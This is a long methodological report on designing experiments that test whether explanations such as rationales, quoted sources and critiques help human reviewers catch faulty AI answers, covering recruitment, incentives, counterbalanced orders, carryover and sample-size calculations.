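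Lim and colleagues conclude that the format people prefer is not the one that best helps them find errors. The plan format got the most votes, but people located errors better with plain step-by-step reasoning and raised fewer false alarms. However, the plan format won by only two votes, and the difference in false alarms, 5 against 2, could easily be chance. People noticed between 92% and 96% of the flawed texts in every format, so the study found no real difference in the ability that matters most to a reviewer who only accepts or rejects. These rates may be high because participants could compare a flawed text with sound versions of the same problem.

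The difference in locating errors is harder to dismiss. People found the right step 21 times out of 22 with step-by-step reasoning and 12 times out of 21 with a plan. But each of these formats had only six flawed texts, so one or two errors in hard-to-spot places could explain much of the gap. Participants' opinions also matched their performance better when the questions were more specific. They most often chose step-by-step reasoning when asked which format made errors easiest to detect, and ordered subproblems, which had the second-best record, when asked which made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong.

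Keeping only problems that the model solved in every format limits what the study can show about harder ones. This filter removed four fifths of the candidates, including every problem on which the model made a natural mistake in any format. The inserted errors are therefore in problems that are easy for the model, but in practice reviewers are needed most for the hard ones. The company doesn't need such a filter, because its stored answers are the same in every arm.

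### Professionals and paid participants

The best reviewers for an experiment are the people who will do the live work. Ziadeh and Knoche found that only 12 of the 41 papers they reviewed had tested a system with the experts it was meant for. Most of the others used crowd workers (people paid to do short tasks online) or data analysts.

The choice between crowd workers and experts may affect the results. In Ziadeh and Knoche's review, nine studies found automation bias, a tendency to follow the AI over one's own judgement, and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The review suggests that crowd workers have little incentive to check the AI's advice properly. That is plausible, but the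 studies also differed in their tasks and AI systems, and there were few of them. The review's breakdown of the nine also adds up to ten. A firmer test would give crowd workers and experts the same outputs and explanations.

Professionals are scarce and may refuse to take part, as many sleep scorers did. Those who agree may be unusually comfortable with AI. The company can partly avoid these problems by grouping its staff by experience, drawing names at random from each group, and giving people paid time for the experiment. Asking for volunteers would be easier but would probably attract AI enthusiasts. Online participants are still useful for pilots and for tasks that members of the public will do themselves.

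### Training and feedback

A reviewer who misreads an explanation can't show how useful it would be to someone who understands it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) gave participants feature scores or a chart of how a prediction changes with one feature, with a short note on what the explanation meant, then asked them questions the explanation could answer and questions it couldn't. With feature scores and the note alone, participants were right 49% of the time overall. A chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits during practice raised this to 62%, and one that also supplied a second explanation raised it to 76%. Neither chatbot was available during the test.

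The company should therefore show reviewers examples of each display helping them and misleading them, such as a quotation that is accurate but irrelevant. The training has to be equally thorough for every display. If reviewers learned only that rationales can be wrong, the experiment would measure the combined effect of the rationale and the warning.

The company could adapt the training sequence that Bin Rawshan and colleagues used. In each of ten cases, participants assigned an explanation made a prediction without it, made another with it, and then saw the right answer. Having to predict before seeing the explanation made them engage with the case. In the team's simulations, virtual participants without an explanation improved with more training cases, while those with signed feature scores did well from the start. If real people behave the same way, a short training period will exaggerate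 the benefit of the scores.

Feedback should normally stop when the main test begins. Reviewers who see the correct answer after each judgment can learn which displays to trust, and they won't have that advantage in a live queue that gives no feedback. Training should continue until reviewers' accuracy levels off, because practice changed the ranking of displays in the Google DeepMind experiment.

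### Pay

Tying pay to the outcome gives reviewers a reason to avoid the mistakes that the company cares about. The company already deducts 20 points for accepting a faulty answer and 9 for rejecting a correct one. It could pay normal wages plus a bonus that starts at 300 points, worth 5 cents each, and cannot fall below zero.

If a third of the 40 answers are faulty, a reviewer who accepts everything would keep a bonus of about $1.70, and one who rejects everything would keep $3. An average reviewer working across all four displays would keep about $6.50 at the error rates in the invented results, so reading the answers pays better than either shortcut. The company should test the bonus in the pilot, because a large one might make reviewers slower and more careful than they are in their normal jobs.

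Flat pay is common and simpler. Xuan and colleagues paid $6.10 for a study they expected to take 15 minutes, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues paid £9 for about 35 minutes. In the second study, random answering best fit the responses of 14.2% of participants, even though everyone had passed a comprehension test. Some of them may have been trying, but passing a test at the start doesn't guarantee useful answers later.

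### Reviewers who ask an AI

A bonus also makes it more tempting to paste each question into a chatbot. A poor reviewer who does this could look excellent, since two AI judges started far ahead of the people in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues. Comprehension questions won't stop anyone determined to use a chatbot, because a chatbot can answer most written ones.

Suppose a fifth of the reviewers follow a chatbot that accepts 15% of the faulty answers, regardless of the display. Overreliance would fall from 64% to 54% in the control and from 43% to 37% with quoted sources. The gap would shrink from 21 points to 17, so the company would underestimate the benefit of the sources. If reviewers turned to the chatbot mainly when they had no explanation, the gap would shrink further.

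The most reliable way to keep reviewers from using a chatbot on the test is to supervise them on a company computer with no access to other websites. For remote reviewers, the software can block copying and record when someone leaves the page, but neither measure detects a person using a phone. The company can also have several popular chatbots review the test answers beforehand, then look more closely at any reviewer who misses the same faults as one of them and finds nearly all the others.

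Asking people directly may help if they lose nothing by answering honestly. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, asked participants at the end whether they had answered honestly and guaranteed that the reply would not affect their pay. The company could ask about AI use in the same way. But if its live reviewers are allowed to consult a chatbot, it should allow the same tool in every arm, because with a ban the experiment would test a different job from the one they actually do.

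### Excluding people before assignment

Quality checks can exclude many online participants. Feng and colleagues, who studied explanations for film recommendations, kept only 759 of the 1,401 people who completed their survey. Bin Rawshan and colleagues screened out 165 people and kept 335. Xuan and colleagues admitted only people with an approval rating of at least 95% on the recruitment platform, and then excluded 4 of 320 for failing attention checks.

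The timing of exclusions matters more than their number. Random assignment still produces comparable groups if researchers remove careless people before assigning anyone to an arm, but if they wait until afterwards, the explanation can influence who stays.

Imagine an experiment in which 100 people see answers alone and 100 see answers with rationales that have no effect. In each group, 80 careful people accept half of the faulty answers and 20 careless people accept all of them, so overreliance is 60% in both. Suppose only the rationale group has to pass a test on how to read a rationale, and the 20 careless people fail and are excluded. Overreliance in that group falls to 50%, so the rationales appear to have reduced it by 10 points. If everyone had taken the same test before being assigned to a group, overreliance would have been 50% in both.

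The screening by Bin Rawshan and colleagues carried this risk. People who would see signed feature scores had to identify the features that pushed towards one prediction, while people who would see unsigned scores had to pick the most important features. Because the questions depended on the explanation, the team must have assigned each person an explanation before it finished screening them. If one test was harder, the people who passed it were probably more able than those who passed the other.

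Feng and colleagues used both approaches. They gave one attention check before assignment, which is safe. After assignment, they removed people who failed a second check, admitted to answering at random or responded too fast. An explanation can affect all three, for example by boring people or giving them more to read. Their outcome was how people rated the recommendations, so removing bored participants could have raised the ratings in one arm more than in another.

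The company tests reviewers on reading, general comprehension and the accept-or-reject rules before it assigns anything. It teaches everyone all four displays, and reviewers who fail a test can retrain and try again. After assignment, it keeps everyone in the main analysis, including reviewers who turn out to be slow, careless or confused, because the live queue will have such reviewers too. It can also report a second analysis that excludes reviewers suspected of using a chatbot, under a rule written in advance, and state how many it removed. Removing a reviewer takes judgements out of every arm, because each reviewer works with all four displays. Removing only the judgements that look too fast would be riskier, because the control shows bare answers, which take less time to read, so it would lose the most judgements.

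## Assigning explanations when reviewers judge many outputs

In a within-reviewer design, such as the company's, each reviewer works with all four displays, so what they learn from one may affect how they perform with the next. The company could avoid this with a between-reviewer design, in which each reviewer uses a single display for the whole test. The choice depends mainly on how much reviewers differ in skill and how much using one display affects their performance with later ones.

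### One display each or all four

In a between-reviewer design, the company would randomly assign 12 of its 48 reviewers to each arm. Each reviewer would judge 40 answers using only that arm's display, so every arm would still collect 480 judgements. Nothing could carry over from another arm, and the test would resemble the live queue, where reviewers will use one display for months.

The drawback is that one group of 12 may happen to be better than another. Suppose three reviewers who each catch 30 percentage points more faults than the average reviewer are all assigned to the critique arm. They would raise that arm's average by 3 × 30 ÷ 12 = 7.5 points, more than the 6-point difference between the critique and quoted sources in the invented results. In a within-reviewer design, the same three people work in every arm, so their skill raises all four averages equally and doesn't affect the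 differences between them. This makes the comparison more precise for the same number of reviewers.

*PLanet* (Bielicke, Berger and colleagues, 2026) presents software that generates and compares assignment plans. The software marks a within-reviewer design as more efficient, with a warning that effects may carry over from one condition to another. Such a design relies on the stronger assumption that a reviewer's performance with one display doesn't depend on which displays came before.

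Researchers who study professionals often accept that assumption because they can't recruit enough people to avoid it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations, with a median of 10 clinicians per study. Only one study randomly assigned each person to a single kind of explanation and calculated the necessary sample size beforehand. It had 118 participants, but they were not experts.

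*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes an experiment with almost the same structure as the company's. In it, 159 radiologists each read 60 different chest X-rays, 15 in each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the radiologist saw an AI prediction and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

### Practice, fatigue and habituation

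Some changes in reviewers' accuracy over a session would happen in any arm. Practice can improve it, as it may have done for the unassisted raters at Google DeepMind, and fatigue can reduce it. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found in a pilot for *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* that more than 20 images tired the participants, so they gave each dermatologist 16. The company's reviewers judge 40 answers, and its pilot should show whether their accuracy drops towards the end.

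These period effects can mislead if every reviewer sees the displays in the same order. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows by how much, in an experiment where 51 high-school students looked for signs of osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with a deliberately fallible classifier. The sessions were 28 days apart, and the researchers randomly chose which students would use the classifier first.

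A panel of three doctors found 27 of the X-rays clear enough to score. On these, the odds of a correct answer in the second session were 0.763 times the odds in the first. A student who was right 80% of the time in the first session would be right about 75% of the time in the second. After adjustment for this decline, the odds of a correct answer were 1.185 times as high with the classifier as without it, a gain that was not statistically significant.

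If all the students had worked alone first, the decline would have made the classifier look harmful, with an apparent effect of 1.185 × 0.763 = 0.90. If they had all started with the classifier, the decline would have exaggerated its benefit, giving an apparent effect of 1.185 ÷ 0.763 = 1.55. Because 27 students worked in one order and 24 in the other, the decline affected both conditions about equally, and adjusting for it barely changed the estimate.

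The decline may not be real, since it did not appear when the researchers scored all 50 X-rays against the original database's labels. But even a small decline could reverse the conclusion of a study with a fixed order.

Reviewers may also habituate, reading the first few explanations carefully and then starting to skim. Varying the order can't cancel this effect, because it affects the explanation arms more than the control, which has no explanations to skim. A test with ten answers per display may therefore overstate how much an explanation will help after a month of use. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to see whether explanation fatigue reduces their engagement.

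### First impressions of the AI

Early mistakes by an AI system can affect how people treat it later. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of older research, summarises an experiment with a simulated decision aid. After people saw the aid make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids and relied more on themselves, unless they learned why the aid might err. The company could explain in everyone's instructions why the model might err, so that an early error does not reduce trust more in one arm than in another.

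There is less evidence about the order of good and bad outputs. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) mentions earlier work by the same team, which found that positive and negative first impressions can affect how much people rely on a system and how they think it works. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes that order also matters in training, where people may learn different things depending on whether they see an AI's weaknesses or strengths first.

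In the company's test, three or four of the ten answers in each block are faulty. A reviewer has about a 9% chance of seeing two faulty answers first, so this would happen to around four of the 48 reviewers. The company can shuffle the answers within each block separately for every reviewer, as *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes for a study of veterinary radiologists. Reviewers in every arm are then equally likely to start with two faulty answers.

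If every reviewer first judges the same twelve practice answers, four of them faulty, and learns the results, they all begin the test with similar experience of the model.

### How one display affects the next

An experiment with medical trainees shows how large carryover can be. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, asked 240 trainees with no experience of reading scans to classify 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. One group worked alone throughout. Another group had an AI system's help with the first 15 scans, including an outline of the suspicious area, some of its measurements and the probability of cancer. Neither group had help with the last 15. On these, the group that had used the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the group that had worked alone.

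In a within-reviewer experiment, those unaided judgements would have been the control, and their score would have been 10 points too high. If half the trainees had worked in that order, the control's average would have risen by about 5 points. In an earlier experiment by the same team, showing the AI's help on screen raised accuracy by 7.7 points, so a carryover of about 5 points could hide most of the benefit.

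Experienced reviewers probably have less to learn than these trainees, who had attended only a one-hour lecture and a short workshop. The carryover also came from having an AI's help at all, and switching from one explanation of an answer to another may cause less of it.

Carryover can also make people perform worse. He and colleagues cite a study in which students used a chatbot that gave them complete solutions to math problems, then did worse when they lost access to it. If the company's reviewers came to depend on rationales in the same way, they might later judge answers without them badly. The control would then look worse than it should, making the rationale appear more helpful than it was.

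Repeating an answer would also be a problem, because reviewers may remember it. A reviewer who has read the critique of the Suez Canal answer will know that the canal opened in 1869 if the question returns without an explanation. The company therefore needs to assign answers so that each one appears in every arm but no reviewer sees the same answer twice.

### The company's assignment

The four displays are the answer alone (A), the rationale (B), quoted sources (C) and the critique (D). The company randomly assigns 12 reviewers to each of four orders of these displays. Each reviewer judges a block of ten answers with one display before moving to the next.

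| Order | First block | Second block | Third block | Fourth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABDC | Answer only | Rationale | Critique | Quoted sources |
| BCAD | Rationale | Quoted sources | Answer only | Critique |
| CDBA | Quoted sources | Critique | Rationale | Answer only |
| DACB | Critique | Answer only | Quoted sources | Rationale |

Each display appears once in every column, so practice and fatigue affect all four equally. A plan with this property is called a Latin square. But it does not necessarily balance which display comes just before which. With the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, for example, the rationale would come just after the bare answer three times but never just before it.

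The company's four orders avoid this. The next table shows which order contains each possible step from one display to another.

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | ABDC | DACB | BCAD |
| B | CDBA | – | BCAD | ABDC |
| C | BCAD | DACB | – | CDBA |
| D | DACB | CDBA | ABDC | – |

Each of the 12 possible steps occurs exactly once. The company could instead use all 24 possible orders and assign two reviewers to each, but using four orders makes it easier to rotate the answers.

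For the rotation, the company divides its 120 answers into 12 sets of ten. Eight sets contain three faulty answers each and four sets contain four each, for a total of 40 faulty answers. Within each order, the first reviewer judges sets 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second judges sets 2, 3, 4 and 5, and so on, until the twelfth judges sets 12, 1, 2 and 3.

Suppose the Suez Canal answer is in set 4. In the order ABDC, reviewer 4 sees it alone in block 1, reviewer 3 sees it with the rationale in block 2, reviewer 2 sees it with the critique in block 3, and reviewer 1 sees it with quoted sources in block 4. In the other three orders, four reviewers again see the answer, each with a different display, but each display falls in a different block. The answer is therefore judged four times in each arm, once in each block.

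This rotation avoids the weakness of the sleep study, in which each display always came with the same patient's recording. As a smaller precaution, the company can renumber the sets at random for each order, so that set 2 does not always follow set 1. It should also not tell reviewers how many faults each block contains, because a reviewer who has already rejected four answers might accept the rest without checking.

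### What balanced orders leave in the results

Balancing spreads carryover across the arms but does not remove it. Suppose that reviewers who have worked with the critique catch 4 percentage points more faults with every later display, perhaps because they have learned to check dates. The control comes after the critique in two of the four orders, CDBA and DACB, so half of the control's judgements benefit and its average rises by 2 points.

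In the invented results, reviewers catch 63% of the faults with the critique and 36% in the control. If carryover added 2 points to the control's figure, its true figure would be 34%, and the critique's advantage would be 29 points instead of 27. The rationale and quoted sources also come after the critique in half of the orders, so they would gain the same 2 points. Carryover would then leave comparisons among the other three displays unchanged but make the critique look 2 points worse against each of them.

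The loss would be smaller if the effect wore off after one block. The control comes immediately after the critique only in DACB, so its average would rise by 1 point.

Carryover is hard to test for in the same data. Baltay and colleagues detected none between their two sessions, but this is weak evidence that there was none. With two conditions and two orders, a lasting effect of the first session looks the same as a difference between the groups assigned to each order. The test therefore compares 27 students with 24 others, and chance differences in skill could hide a carryover of several points.

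### Blocks or a mixture

The company could also mix the displays, so that a reviewer sees a critique, then a bare answer, then a quotation. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes a survey of physicians in which each image came with no AI help, an AI diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with the important regions highlighted, or a diagnosis with similar images.

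If the software randomly mixes the displays for each reviewer, practice and fatigue affect every arm equally on average, so the orders don't need to be balanced. But a reviewer with 40 answers would change displays about 30 times, instead of three times if each display came in one block. They would have little chance to get used to any display, and would repeatedly judge answers shown alone just after seeing another display.

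Mixing also makes lasting carryover worse. In a random sequence of ten critiques and ten bare answers, each bare answer has a 1 in 11 chance of coming before all the critiques. If the first critique produced the 4-point lasting gain, about 91% of the control's judgements would benefit, which would raise the control's average by 3.6 points, compared with 2 points when the company uses blocks.

Blocks suit the company because its live reviewers will use one display for everything. A mixture would be more realistic if the live system showed explanations only for some answers, such as those the model had low confidence in. Reviewers would then switch between answers with and without explanations in their normal work, and they might take a missing explanation as a sign that the answer was safe.

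### Reducing the effect of earlier displays

A break between blocks lets reviewers rest and may reduce the suspicion they feel after reading several critiques in a row, but it won't make them forget a useful checking habit. Long breaks also lead some participants to drop out. Baltay and colleagues enrolled 68 students, and 17 missed the second session after a 28-day gap. The researchers attribute this to illness and scheduling conflicts, but they had too little information to tell whether the students who left differed from those who stayed.

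Practice before the test reduces how much reviewers improve during it, and one or two unscored answers at the start of each block give them time to adjust to a new display. But if reviewers practice with all four displays, they will have seen critiques before working in the control condition and may have learned from them. The experiment then compares the displays for people who know all four, and the results may differ for people who have used only one.

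The company can also analyse the first blocks separately, since no reviewer has yet been tested with another display. Each arm has 12 reviewers and 120 judgements, one for each answer, with 40 of them on faulty answers. That is enough data to notice if the critique's 27-point advantage over the control disappears, but far too little to detect carryover of 2 points.

Results from first blocks can also be erratic. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, explanations came as text in one part and as heat maps in the other. Early in the task, students who began with text were right 43.1% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those who began with heat maps. The researchers draw no strong conclusion from this gap because they had only 27 students. The two parts also used different AI models, so the predictions differed as well as the explanations. The company should plan its first-block analysis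 in advance and report it beside the main result, whichever display does better. If it used the first-block results only when they looked different, it would often be responding to chance.

A between-reviewer design is the most reliable way to prevent carryover, provided that reviewers train only on the display they will use. It suits experiments where reviewers learn lasting lessons from an explanation, or where many reviewers can be recruited cheaply. The company has only 48 reviewers, who may differ widely in skill, so a within-reviewer design is better unless the pilot shows strong carryover, for example if reviewers judge answers without explanations much better after a block of critiques than before one.

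### Showing the answer first and the explanation later

Some experiments use a staged reveal, in which reviewers judge the same output before and after they see the explanation. Each comparison involves one reviewer and one output, so it isn't affected by differences in reviewers' skill or in the difficulty of the outputs. But reviewers have also had more time and another look at the output by the second judgement, so the explanation may not be the only reason their judgement changes.

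In the puzzle study, students answered alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation. Adding the explanation did not raise accuracy. A separate analysis of 206 trials showed no sign that explanations helped students notice the AI's mistakes. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong in 98 of these trials, and that students were right in 33 of those both before and after the explanation. In the 108 trials where the AI was right, the number of correct answers fell from 70 to 67.

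This might understate what the explanations could do, because students had already committed to an answer twice and may have been reluctant to change it again. In a second experiment, the same team randomly assigned 100 students to five groups and showed any explanation together with the AI's answer. Accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups with AI help, and explanations made no significant difference. This makes reluctance less likely to be the whole reason for the earlier result, but with 20 students per group, the second experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

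The first study also ended a part of the test once a student's initial answers had differed from the AI's four times. This complicates comparisons between text and heat maps, because students saw more puzzles if they agreed with the AI more often. It does not distort the comparison between stages, because each puzzle went through all three.

A fixed sequence also makes small gains hard to interpret. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with both the prediction and an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the explanation added. The last increase was not statistically significant. Even if it were real, it could have come from practice or further thought. When neurosurgeons changed a decision in response to an explanation, the change was for the worse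 31% of the time.

Asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the AI's output doesn't necessarily change how well they work without help. In the session with the classifier, Baltay and colleagues had students complete a checklist and record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. By the original labels, 60.4% of these first diagnoses were right, the same as in the session without AI. But this comparison can't show whether committing to a diagnosis made students more or less willing to follow the classifier afterwards.

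A staged reveal, in which reviewers judge an answer before and after seeing an explanation, needs a control group that judges twice without one. Suppose the company's reviewers accept 64% of faulty answers at first and 55% after seeing a critique. If a control group goes from 64% to 60% after a prompt to look again, the second look accounts for 4 of the 9 points and the critique for 5. The company needs a staged reveal only if its live system will also show the explanation after the answer, for example when a reviewer clicks a button. Otherwise, it should show the two together.

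### Dermatologists who saw the same images twice

Chanda and colleagues ran the two phases weeks apart. Their 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. In the first phase, they saw an AI system's diagnosis. In the second, they also saw an explanation that named the relevant features and outlined them on the image.

The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each dermatologist had 16 images, so the gain of 2.8 points amounts to less than half an image per person.

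The phase without explanations always came first. At least two weeks later, and three weeks later on average, the dermatologists saw the same images in the same order with explanations. The gain therefore combines the effect of the explanations with any effect of practice, memory or a change in effort. Even a small improvement from doing the task a second time could account for the gain. But if the dermatologists were less careful in the second phase, the explanations could have helped more than the measured gain shows.

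The team did not tell the dermatologists that the images were the same, and cited research showing that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That research used radiological images and addressed only memory. A dermatologist who recognises none of the images may still have become better at the task. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first phase may have influenced the second, and that differences in diligence could have raised or lowered accuracy in either phase.

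Eye tracking gives some evidence that the dermatologists were not rushing through the second phase. When they agreed with the AI, their eyes settled on an average of 16.7 points per image, up from 14.2 in the first phase. But the second screen also had more to look at. Twenty-five of the dermatologists took part on site with a more precise eye tracker, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant. They went through the phases in the same order, so their results have the same problem.

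Other radiology experiments show how the order and choice of cases affect results. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analyses three versions of the chest X-ray experiment. In the first, 159 radiologists read different cases in each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists read every case in all four conditions, in separate sessions and in varied sequences. This spreads practice across the conditions, but radiologists can still remember a case. In the third, 35 radiologists got the AI's help only when they reviewed the same 50 cases a second time. Martin points out that this version combines the effect of the AI with the effect of seeing a case again, the same problem as in the dermatologist study.

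Chanda and colleagues could have avoided both problems with the images they had. They prepared three separate sets of 16 images and gave each dermatologist one set. Each dermatologist could instead have judged one set with bare diagnoses and another with explanations, with half of them seeing the explanations first. There are six ways to choose a first and a second set from the three, and the explanations can come with either the first or the second, which gives 12 plans with about six dermatologists for each. Two sessions would still be sensible, because 32 images in one sitting would exceed the limit of 20 that the pilot suggested.

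## How many reviewers and outputs are needed

With 48 reviewers and 120 answers, the company can reliably detect differences between displays only above a certain size. To find that size, it needs to calculate its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting. It can then compare this figure with the smallest difference that would change its decision and with the difference it can realistically expect.

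### The smallest effect worth detecting

Suppose a reviewer takes six extra seconds to read the quoted sources. If reviewer time costs one cent a second, the sources are worth showing only if they save more than six cents per answer. With a 10% fault rate, that means reducing overreliance by more than 6 percentage points without changing underreliance.

This target comes from the company's own costs. Many researchers instead use a conventional effect size, such as a Cohen's d of 0.2 (small) or 0.5 (medium). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

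*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), a study with four groups, used the default effect size in G\*Power, a program for calculating sample sizes. The default is 0.25 on a related scale, f, which corresponds to a d of about 0.5 between two groups. The calculation gave a sample size of 230 participants. In the three-group experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 207 people would give a 90% chance of detecting a medium effect. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) also reports a calculation for a "medium" effect, but gives it as a d of 0.25, apparently confusing the two scales. A team can't learn from a conventional effect size whether explanations are likely to have an effect that large, or whether a smaller one would be worth having.

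### The effect to expect

The average benefit of an explanation in past experiments is far below a medium effect size. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people who had no AI support (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who saw the prediction alone. The second comparison, which involved 7,706 participants, measures what the explanation adds.

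| Comparison of explained predictions with predictions alone | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature scores | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
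| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If reviewers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 13 points, an effect size of 0.09 is a gain of about 1.2 points. Detecting it would take about 1,940 people in each of two groups, compared with 64 per group for a medium effect size of 0.5.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Reported gains were larger in studies at higher risk of bias, and the difference between the three risk levels was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The sources of bias risk included poorly described randomisation and the exclusion of participants after assignment. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. The evidence for the middle group is unclear because Haag reports both a p-value of 0.02 and an interval that includes zero, which are inconsistent.

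The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49), but the types may still differ in effect, because the intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. The three types don't include the critiques and quoted sources that the company wants to test. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because of carryover, so the average comes entirely from between-reviewer designs.

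An average can also hide exceptions. When Haag removed five outlying results from the 68 comparisons, the average barely changed, but most of the variation between studies disappeared. So a few explanations seem to have done much better or worse than the rest. For example, accuracy in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues was 24 points higher with a model's explanation than with its answer alone.

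The company should therefore choose a sample size large enough to detect the smallest worthwhile effect. Haag's average suggests that the true effect may be smaller than that, in which case the most useful result would be an interval narrow enough to show that the display isn't worth its cost.

Standardised effects are also hard to carry over from one experiment to another. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) shows this with data on how fast 1,020 people recognised words. Showing a related string of letters first made people about 16 milliseconds faster. The standardised effect, d, calculated from each person's averages, was 0.19 with 20 words and 0.87 with 420. Averages over more words are less noisy, so the standard deviation shrinks and d grows even though the effect in milliseconds stays the same. The company can avoid this problem by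 planning in percentage points.

### The variance of a difference between arms

Suppose the company scores each verdict as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A simple model splits the score into parts:

score = arm average + reviewer's skill + answer's easiness + reviewer's response to the arm + answer's response to the arm + residual

In the within-reviewer design, the reviewers' skill and the outputs' easiness cancel out when the company subtracts one arm's average from another's. But differences in how participants respond to the conditions still make the comparison less certain, as *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows.

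Some reviewers might do unusually well with quotations, and others unusually badly. Let a be the variance of these personal responses within one arm. The average response of R reviewers has a variance of a/R. The difference between two arms' averages has a variance of 2a/R, because the two variances add.

Answers also respond differently. A quotation might settle one question but, like the sentence about *Aida*, be useless for another. If b is the variance of these responses and I is the number of answers, they contribute 2b/I. The residual is the unpredictable part of each verdict, such as a moment of inattention. If its variance is e and each arm has N judgements, it contributes 2e/N. Assuming that all these responses and residuals are independent, the total is:

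variance of the difference = 2a/R + 2b/I + 2e/N

For the company, suppose that a = 0.004, b = 0.006 and e = 0.16. The value of e is plausible because a verdict that is right 75% of the time has a total variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, and lasting differences between reviewers and between answers account for some of it. With R = 48, I = 120 and N = 480:

variance = 0.00017 + 0.00010 + 0.00067 = 0.00093

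The square root of this variance is the standard error, 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to reach that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 × 3.1 = 8.6 points (calculated before rounding). Correcting for three comparisons with the control raises the multiplier to about 3.2 and the minimum detectable effect to about 9.8 points.

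In the invented results, quoted sources raise accuracy by 9 points, which is close to this limit. The rationale raises it by 2 points, which the experiment would probably not detect.

### Comparing the two designs

In a between-reviewer design with 12 reviewers per arm, differences in reviewers' skill no longer cancel out. If skill has a variance of 0.01, the first term becomes 2 × (0.01 + 0.004) ÷ 12 = 0.0023, which is more than the whole variance in the within-reviewer design. The standard error rises to 5.6 points and the minimum detectable effect to 15.6 points. To match the within-reviewer design's precision, the company would need about 43 reviewers per arm, or 172 in total, instead of 48.

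A study with more arms needs more judgements to detect the same effect. Adding a placebo as a fifth arm while keeping the total at 1,920 judgements would raise the minimum detectable effect in the within-reviewer design from 8.6 to 9.3 points. Brysbaert and Stevens warn that standard software can hide this need. In one of their examples, G\*Power calculates a sample size of 34 participants for two conditions but only 28 for three, because it assumes that each participant will provide an extra measurement. They advise increasing the number of observations along with the number of conditions.

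### Faulty answers and cost

Accuracy uses all 120 answers, but overreliance uses only the 40 faulty ones. With I = 40 and N = 160, the minimum detectable effect is 13.9 points. The true minimum could be slightly higher, because verdicts are less predictable when reviewers catch about half of the faults. If e were 0.20, the minimum would be 15.3 points.

The experiment can therefore detect reductions in overreliance as large as the 21 points with quoted sources and the 27 points with the critique. It can't reliably detect the 6-point difference between those two displays. It also can't reliably show whether a display exceeds the company's limit on harm, which excludes any display that raises overreliance by more than 2 points. In the invented results, the rationale raised overreliance by 6 points, but the 95% interval would run from about −4 to 16. The company can still reject the rationale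 as a precaution, but it can't say it has shown that the rationale is harmful.

The primary outcome, cost per answer, combines two error rates. At the company's fault rate and costs, it equals 1.0 × overreliance + 0.9 × underreliance. The variance of a difference in overreliance is 0.00247. For underreliance, with 80 correct answers and 320 judgements per arm, it is 0.00132. If the chance errors in the two rates are independent:

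variance of the difference in cost = 1.0² × 0.00247 + 0.9² × 0.00132 = 0.00353

This gives a standard error of 0.059 and a minimum detectable saving of about 0.17 per answer. The experiment could therefore reliably detect savings as large as the 0.237 with quoted sources and 0.243 with the critique, but it would have only about a 17% chance of detecting a true saving of 0.06, the smallest worthwhile saving. If the estimated saving were zero, the confidence interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.12, so a worthwhile saving would still be possible.

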